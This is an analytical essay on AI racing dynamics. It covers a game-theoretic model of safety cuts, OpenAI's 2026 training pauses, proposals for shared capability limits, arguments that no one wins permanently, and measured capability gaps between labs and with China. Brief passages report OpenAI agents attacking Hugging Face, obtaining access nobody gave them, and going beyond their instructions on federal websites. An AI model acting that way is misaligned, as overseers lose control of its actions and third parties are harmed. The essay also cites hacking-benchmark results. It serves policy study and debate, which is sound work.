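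The teams stop cutting safety at s = μ/(en), which here is 0.4. At that level the winner succeeds only 40% of the time, so a win is worth 0.4, and a further cut would gain 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002, the same amount it would lose. The risk of disaster has risen from zero to 60%. Each team still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but its chance of winning safely has fallen from 20% to 8%. Every team is worse off, which is the clearest sense in which a race can defeat its own purpose.

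With only two teams, the first cut would gain 0.005 and also cost 0.005, since each team wins half the time, so neither has a reason to begin. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster, again with μ at 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
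| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does knowing how capable the teams are. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risks to compete, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If skill matters twice as much (μ = 4), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

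None of these percentages is a forecast, because nobody knows the value of μ for AI. The model also leaves out governments and agreements, and has each team choose only once. It assumes that a team taking every precaution is certain to succeed, which Tegmark would deny.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner replies that a country well ahead has room to be careful, and the same model gives him some support. When every team knows every capability, a leader ahead by Δ can set its safety at Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams, up to the maximum of 1. At that level, overtaking would be so risky that the runner-up prefers to lose. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% risk of disaster, a lead of 0.5 leaves 50%, and a lead of 1 leaves none. But halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, so at an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.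 A policy that widens the lead by making the rival more hostile could therefore leave the leader no safer. Katzke and Futerman would add that a rival has most reason to attack a leader that is visibly pulling away.

The same arithmetic shows the problem with restraint by one team. In the example with five teams at a safety of 0.4, if one team returns to complete safety and the other four carry on, its chance of winning drops from 20% to about 3%, while the overall risk of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%. If all five return together, the risk disappears and each keeps its one-in-five chance of winning. Advocates of racing are right that a team acting carefully on its own mostly helps a less careful team win, but that is equally an argument for an agreement among all the teams.

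It also depends on how much speed a team gives up to be safe, and the blogger Scott Alexander thinks the loss is small. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he considers American bills from 2025 that would make the largest companies disclose their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guesses that the tests would cost a company like OpenAI $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him, however, that delay and complexity would bring the figure closer to 1%. He allows another 1% for later rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

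If the rules raised costs by 2%, a tenfold American advantage in computing power would shrink to about 9.8-fold. Alexander equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead scales with the logarithm of the computing advantage, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

Chip exports matter far more in his account. He cites a think tank's projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing direct sales of advanced chips could cut that to about twice as much. Alexander adds that safety rules might help the American side, because the security needed to contain a hostile AI would also protect data centres from Chinese spies.

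OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that by August 2026 monitoring was adding about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. That is more than the 1% of training costs Alexander expected laws to add, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's covers only part of its work. Even if all American AI work needed 20% more computing power, the tenfold advantage would shrink only to 8.3-fold, a loss of one to two months by the same conversion. Alexander's conclusion therefore holds for rules and safeguards of this kind, but not for delaying AGI by a couple of decades, because no existing lead could cover a wait that long.

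### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

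OpenAI paused training partly because of early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety framework had already committed it to pausing at that level, and that the company had never paused any development over safety until then. An advance promise can evidently affect what a company does, even when keeping it is expensive.

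Anthropic did not follow. It had published a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September Altman told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories.

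In late September, OpenAI announced that it had paused work on its most capable models, again on its own. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

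These pauses are good evidence against the claim that competition prevents a leading company from stopping, but much weaker evidence that a company could stop for long enough to solve a hard problem. Neither lasted close to the six months Aschenbrenner wanted in reserve, and the August pause covered only some of OpenAI's training.

The competitive harm from pausing is also hard to judge. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman, who wrote in November that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". But Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it could probably find other uses for the chips it had freed from training. Both pauses also followed incidents, and pausing after an incident works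 only if people can recover from the first serious failure, which Tegmark doubts.

We can infer little about governments from the pauses. Condon reports that Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and meant to keep it that way. He said this in the same week that he agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers. Trump took the lead as a reason to keep going, whereas Aschenbrenner had wanted a lead so that the country would be able to slow down.

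### Proposals for agreed limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They also warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Tegmark had said something similar two years earlier, but he wanted to stop before AGI, while they want to continue one limit at a time.

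An agreement needs limits that can be measured, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026)). Each company would promise not to pass a certain score until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

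Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own results on a closely related measure and offered to collaborate. But the measure describes a model before reinforcement learning, so Kaplan argued that it misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he said "may be a more dangerous path".

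Limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving their models runs into a similar difficulty. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does towards the limit. Exempting safety research would let companies put their remaining computing power to good use, but it would also tempt them to relabel other work as safety. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. The difficulty of separating the two kinds of work counts against Katzke and Futerman's hope that forbidden work will be easy to recognise, since satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

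Publishing results can also make a race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk of disaster rises from 33% to 42% when two hostile teams learn each other's capabilities. But companies can't check whether others are keeping an agreement without such information, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder. Exchanging results is safest when a deal already restrains both sides. By 4 December, OpenAI and Anthropic had exchanged results without such a deal.

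Anthropic has given fairly direct evidence that rivalry affects how it works. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic said it would expect these figures to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development.

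Amodei now wants legislation as well as voluntary steps. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of his proposed principles is a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. An American law like this could restrain companies that would never slow down voluntarily, but it could not restrain Chinese developers.

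## The case that the contest has no final winner

Some researchers who expect AI to be enormously important reject the second premise of the racing argument, that whoever has superintelligence first can gain lasting control of the world. They think nobody will win for good, because AI will change economies and armies over many years, as electricity did, while the knowledge of how to build it keeps spreading. If they are right, a rival that no agreement restrains is less frightening than it would be if it could win permanently.

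### AI as a normal technology

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. The word does not imply that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They offer their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

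"AI as Normal Technology" separates stages that people often run together. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as an AI code editor. People and companies must then adopt the products and reorganise their work around them, which is usually the slowest part. In slides of the same title, Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

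In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a lead of a few months over China would not be critical. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and nobody can keep secrets on that scale. They therefore expect countries to develop AI at roughly the same pace and to differ in how well they use it. They consider the usual comparison with nuclear weapons misleading, because an atomic explosion is unmistakable and changes the balance of power at once. Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that a country two years behind in AI has slightly worse AI, much as America's enemies had slightly worse planes after it invented the stealth bomber. He contrasts this with a country without nuclear weapons, which has only ordinary bombs.

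The final winner could also be an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this possibility by distinguishing capability, which is how well a system solves tasks, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that a system's power depends on the access people give it, so people can withhold power however capable the system becomes. This is less reassuring than it was in 2025, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained access that nobody had given them. The distinction is a stronger argument against a human winner, because someone with a model that can plan a naval campaign still needs ships to carry it out.

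Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position when they founded the research organisation STABL. They chart the debate on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who therefore look mainly to slower progress for safety. People in the opposite corner understand the obstacles but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but its effects to come at the pace of human and organisational change.

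In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues start from this delay and then ask whether regulators and researchers could make testing faster. If people can remove such delays, the case against a final winner becomes more complicated, because a government willing to skip trials, or to send untested weapons to its army, might gain on a more careful one.

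### Using a technology better than its inventors

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reached a similar view by studying the industrial revolutions. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and combine well with other inventions. Ding argues that a country rises by spreading such a technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, which depends heavily on training enough engineers who can apply it. Many scholars had argued instead that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

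According to the older theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States, because its companies dominated consumer electronics and other new industries in the 1980s. Instead, computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, and American productivity boomed in the 1990s. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews that mostly find Ding's argument persuasive, along with his reply. One reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up, because it had far fewer people and avoided economic reform. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's output reached 71% of America's, and its output per person about 85%. Those figures show that Japan came close, but they don't show that computers were the reason it failed to catch up.

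Ding's theory explains how one leading power replaces another, as the United States replaced Britain. A lead can be very valuable and last for decades, but in these cases it was never permanent.

Ding (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, uses this history to criticize Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028. Anthropic had written that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding finds that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through weapons. He also disputes that China would win if its models were as good as America's. China has strong cloud computing companies, for instance, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

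### Innovations that others can copy or buy

Ding writes about countries, but the economist Robin Hanson had an older argument about single projects, which he defended in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Hanson's view, progress comes mostly from many small innovations, and any one project makes only a few of those it uses. Others can copy its innovations or buy the products that contain them. A project trying to pull ahead of the world economy would therefore sell its rivals the means to keep up, unless it shut itself off and replaced all the improvements that everyone else gets from one another.

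*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how AI advances spread to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. But competitors could see that the approach succeeded, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Abilities also spread through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A leader that hurries may therefore speed up its competitors too.

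Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, huge investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers and researchers who change jobs. However, AI runs on the chips that this lithography makes, so part of a lead in AI is durable too. A company could also make copying harder by publishing nothing and keeping its best models for its own researchers, which would leave rivals only espionage and recruitment.

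### If AI does the research

Such a company could become far more dangerous to its competitors through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The small innovations in Hanson's argument would then come from vast numbers of AIs doing research in the company's own data centres, and the company would no longer need to trade ideas with the rest of the world.

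Ding's pattern might also break, because an AI that does an engineer's work might be able to redesign a factory around itself, which electricity could not do. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers in the discussion with Ding, ask whether self-replication could become the main driver of AI's spread. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Someone seeking control also wouldn't need AI to spread everywhere. An enemy that had already used AI to transform its army and weapons factories would be dangerous even if hospitals and law firms were slow to adopt it.

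Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research has other bottlenecks, such as computing power, cost and data that can come only from acting in the real world. Ding points to an OpenAI team of three engineers that built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and he expects the adjustment to be much harder for a whole economy or army. But one small team's experience is thin evidence about what later models will need. Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor all accept that self-improving AI could prove them wrong. A reader of Ding's newsletter objected that he gives the possibility little more than a sentence. The objection is fair, because self-improvement is the most likely way for AI to depart from the history Ding relies on.

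Arbel and Tokson argue that self-improvement would produce a durable lead only if growth were exponential. They expect diminishing returns instead, which would let competitors catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. If growth is exponential, the size of the lead depends on how fast it is. Suppose that the leader's ability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year and a follower is six months behind. The follower always has about 71% of the leader's ability. If self-improvement makes ability double every month, the same delay leaves the follower with only one sixty-fourth. A follower that starts the same process six months later stays six months behind unless the leader slows down.

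Kapoor and colleagues propose watching for AI that can do open-ended research, where no simple check shows whether the work has succeeded. AI has improved rapidly at tasks that are easy to verify, but they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, because AI is taking over more and more of the laboratories' research and such results can quickly become outdated.

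Better evidence that one project can pull away would be a leader whose progress kept accelerating without a matching increase in chips or staff, while the time its followers needed to catch up did not shrink. Hanson's pattern would still hold if progress became ten times faster and followers also caught up ten times faster, but not if they still needed six months or more. Good papers by AI would not be enough to prove that a project can pull away, since a rival's agents might write equally good ones soon afterwards.

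### What is left to compete for

If nobody can gain lasting control, reaching AGI first does not decide what happens to the galaxies, so that reason for racing disappears. Arbel and Tokson point out that a country could make a military lead permanent only by using it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent subordination.

Countries still have ordinary reasons to compete, since AI can make a country richer and better armed without letting it rule anyone else. Anthropic can therefore reject the idea of a finish line and still want a lead without contradicting itself. Arbel and Tokson also think an American lead is worth having, but they value it as they would a lead in any other competitive industry. Governments normally keep weighing costs against benefits even when a drug or car company has foreign rivals.

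A gradual advantage can look like a stronger reason to race than a decisive one. It requires fewer assumptions, and it benefits even a country that is only slightly ahead, whereas control of the long-term future would go entirely to one winner. These are good reasons to expect governments and investors to keep competing, but they do much less to justify risking a catastrophe, because the gain is smaller and a catastrophe would be just as bad.

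Suppose nobody gains lasting control, and being ahead makes the future 2% better for our side than being behind. As in the earlier example, racing raises our chance of being ahead from 70% to 85%, and the chance of keeping the AI under control is 80% without racing. Racing is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of keeping the AI under control by less than about a quarter of a percentage point. The five-point fall in that example would be worthwhile only if being ahead made the future about 65% better.

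Someone who sees no danger of losing control can ignore that calculation, but then has to explain why the race is urgent. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander complains that people call alignment unimportant because AI is just another technology, yet also say there is no time for it because the race must be won. A country that falls behind in an ordinary technology can usually catch up, and AI powerful enough to make winning essential would also make alignment more important than ever.

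A long contest also calls for different policies from a short one. On Ding's account, a country should train more people to use AI and help businesses adopt it. He is sceptical of export controls because, if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, China has time to develop its own advanced chips, and the controls may encourage it to do so. Amodei defends the controls because he expects the critical period to come much sooner. People who agree that nobody will win for good can therefore still disagree about chip controls if they differ on how soon AI will matter.

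## How long leads in AI capability have lasted

Leads in AI have been short so far. The top American companies overtake one another within weeks, and the best Chinese models have usually been less than a year behind. This counts against the idea that whoever gets ahead stays ahead, although all the evidence comes from a period when AI improved at a fairly steady pace.

### Putting a gap into months

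A capability lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader's AI can do now. Nobody can know this in advance, so researchers measure how long ago the leader first had a model better than the follower's newest one.

Comparing models requires a common scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one of the most widely used, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

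For example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Kimi K2.6 narrowly beat GPT-5, which was more than eight months old, so its lag was no longer than GPT-5's age.

The range is wide because companies release models only every few weeks or months, and a follower's model rarely matches one of the leader's earlier scores exactly. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth trend line for each side and compare the lines. The gap can also be estimated by dividing the difference in points by the yearly rate of progress, but that estimate can change within days. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best American model was about six points, or five months, ahead. Three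 days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly eight points, or more than six months. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is about nine months of progress.

Two other problems tend to make the gap look smaller than it is. First, companies don't always release their best models, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public results. Second, followers may train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks. Epoch notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests.

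DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from the spring of 2026, shows how much the choice of tests matters. DeepSeek itself put the model three to six months behind the best, according to Asia Times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), thought DeepSeek's published scores made it look only about two months behind. On CAISI's own tests, which it chose before seeing any results, the model was about as good as GPT-5 and eight months behind. These are some of the scores, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison:

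| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

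GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are close in mathematics and science, where both are near the maximum score. They are much further apart on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public. To combine such results, CAISI estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. On its scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

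### Leads between American companies

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169, and a five-point gain usually takes about four months. Anthropic's lead lasted about eight days, until Epoch reported on 17 November that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

OpenAI had begun those four months of work before the eight days started. Both companies are always working on their next models, and the public sees only the release dates. A company can lose first place while its unreleased models are still ahead, or keep it because a rival is slow to release a better model.

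The lead has changed quickly before. According to the scores Epoch published in May, first place changed hands between Google and OpenAI four times from mid-November 2025 to early March 2026. One of Google's leads lasted two weeks. The differences were often smaller than the margin of error, so for much of that time nobody was clearly ahead.

Which model leads can also depend on the subject. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 when it came out, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. (Epoch's scores change as it adds results, so it later had GPT-6 Astra at 169.) The software engineering result matters if the fear is that AI will speed up AI research, since much of that research is programming.

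A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two leaders and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How far behind China is

Chinese developers took 14 months to surpass GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That is the largest gap Epoch AI found between January 2023 and the end of 2025. The smallest was four months, and the average was seven. In the spring of 2026, CAISI estimated the gap at eight months, close to that average. That April, Kyle Chan likewise told a House committee that China's best models were "several months or more" behind.

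Moonshot's Kimi K3 challenged this account in July. It came out a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, and beat both at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website or app that users see (Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026)). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that China had caught up.

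"Caught up" is too strong, because the time between two releases does not measure the gap in capability. Kimi K3 was still behind both American models in the overall ranking that Flanders-China cites. Since it had not matched Fable 5, it was at least 37 days behind, but the ranking alone doesn't show how much more. The gap was plainly larger on hacking tests.

By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-developing chips and a crackdown on distillation.

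News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it sound small. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Converting these figures to months requires knowing how fast the scores rise. The figures also depend heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek V4 Pro was three percentage points behind in one of CAISI's mathematics tests and 39 behind in hacking.

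CAISI's eight-month estimate is the most careful of the 2026 estimates, because it includes private tests that CAISI could not pick to suit the result. Kimi K3 may have narrowed the gap for a while in the summer, but the November estimate suggests that the narrowing did not last.

### Closed and open-weight models

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how long a company can keep a new ability to itself before anyone can download something similar. Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the difference in their scores could plausibly be due to chance, and found an average lag of four months. When the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months.

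Epoch's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by its measure the gap had widened slightly. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the gap had narrowed. It now estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Both organisations now put the gap at around half a year.

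The open-weight gap is largely the same as the Chinese gap, because nearly all of China's leading models have been open-weight. CAISI thought GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out. The two gaps may soon differ, though. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be starting to keep their best models closed.

### How soon rivals matched Claude Mythos Preview

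A general score may not show a lead in one dangerous ability, such as the one Claude Mythos Preview had in hacking. It could find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. No head-to-head test shows when a rival matched it, but results for other models give a rough idea.

Kimi K3 was still well behind the American leaders three months later. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target computer, while Kimi K3 did this with none.

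The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Four publicly available closed models had already completed it, and the best of them succeeded six or seven times in ten. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected companies.

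OpenAI caught up faster. Its August pause was partly a response to early signs of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the finished model, which was out by October, scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI therefore probably matched Mythos Preview within four to six months, and possibly sooner with an earlier model. The best open-weight models took more than three months, but it is unclear how much more.

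That is a long time in computer security. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same head start could have found those bugs first.

### How followers catch up

Followers benefit because training a model of a given quality takes less and less computing power. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a model would take about a sixth as much computing power to train a year from now as it does today. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be able to train today's best model about 15 months from now, if it learned of every improvement.

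*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years, and fifteen months falls within that range. But the measured gap is only about half as long, so something else must be helping the followers.

Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2, within two points of GPT-5, less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained it with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh of the figure for GPT-5. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues found, six months would reduce the compute needed only by a factor of about 2.4, leaving a factor of almost five to explain. Moonshot may have had better engineers, copied from American models or trained for the benchmarks. Epoch also labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the real difference may be smaller.

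Ideas spread through published papers and people who change jobs. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly offered individual researchers up to $1 billion, which suggests how much companies value what these researchers know. Sometimes a follower only needs to learn that a method works, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's o1.

Distillation is quicker still, because the follower can learn from the leader's finished product. Anthropic calls unauthorised distillation "systematic industrial espionage" and cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, who said it lets Chinese laboratories avoid building their own supply of training data. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have turned into a security issue. In April 2026 the White House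 published a memo on how to curb it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a way to coordinate against it.

A follower can distil only what the leader lets customers use, so distillation alone can bring the follower close to the leader but not ahead. Distillation may also copy some skills better than others. The Decoder suggests that distillation could help explain why Kimi K3 is so much worse at hacking than one would expect from its general scores.

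Chinese companies also get hold of American chips. Anthropic describes a case in which US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US controls do not stop this because they cover chip sales, not the use of chips from abroad. Stealing the weights of the leader's model, the numbers that make it work, would be the fastest way to catch up, since the thief would have the model at once.

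### Chips, money and secrecy

Advocates of chip controls expect the gap to widen as the difference in computing power grows. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic forecast that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, citing an analysis of the two companies' roadmaps. Huawei's percentage can fall even while its output grows, if Nvidia's grows faster.

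These figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves on the American side, and other chipmakers and all the American chips that companies own, smuggle or rent on the Chinese side. Anthropic also cites a study that estimates the overall American advantage at about 11 times if the United States tightens its controls, less than half the 25 times implied by the Huawei figure for 2026.

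Chan told the committee that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, lack capital as well as chips. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, although its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in the six months after it went public. Investors may therefore end the shortage of capital before China's chipmakers can make enough chips.

It is less clear how directly more chips lead to better models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan says outside estimates of its training compute have usually been too high. But in its May 2026 paper on 2028, Anthropic wrote that most gains "have historically come from" using more computing power. The two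 statements may cover different periods, but readers of the May paper could easily have concluded that the side with more chips automatically gets better models.

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new ideas. On this view, a country with more chips gets ahead by running more experiments and finding better algorithms. It then stays ahead only until others learn what it found, so secrecy matters as well as chips.

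If a company kept its best model for its own staff, rivals could not distil it and outsiders could no longer measure the company's lead. Anthropic partly did this with Mythos Preview. But keeping a model back for years is much harder than doing so for a few months, because a company that sells nothing has to pay for its chips some other way, and its staff can still leave for a competitor.

### Six months at two speeds

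No company or country has yet turned a lead in AI into a monopoly, and leads have not lasted long enough to make that easy. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants for the United States would be longer than nearly every gap Epoch has measured. Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to be far enough ahead to pause for six months to work on safety, but a pause that long would use up most of the lead CAISI found.

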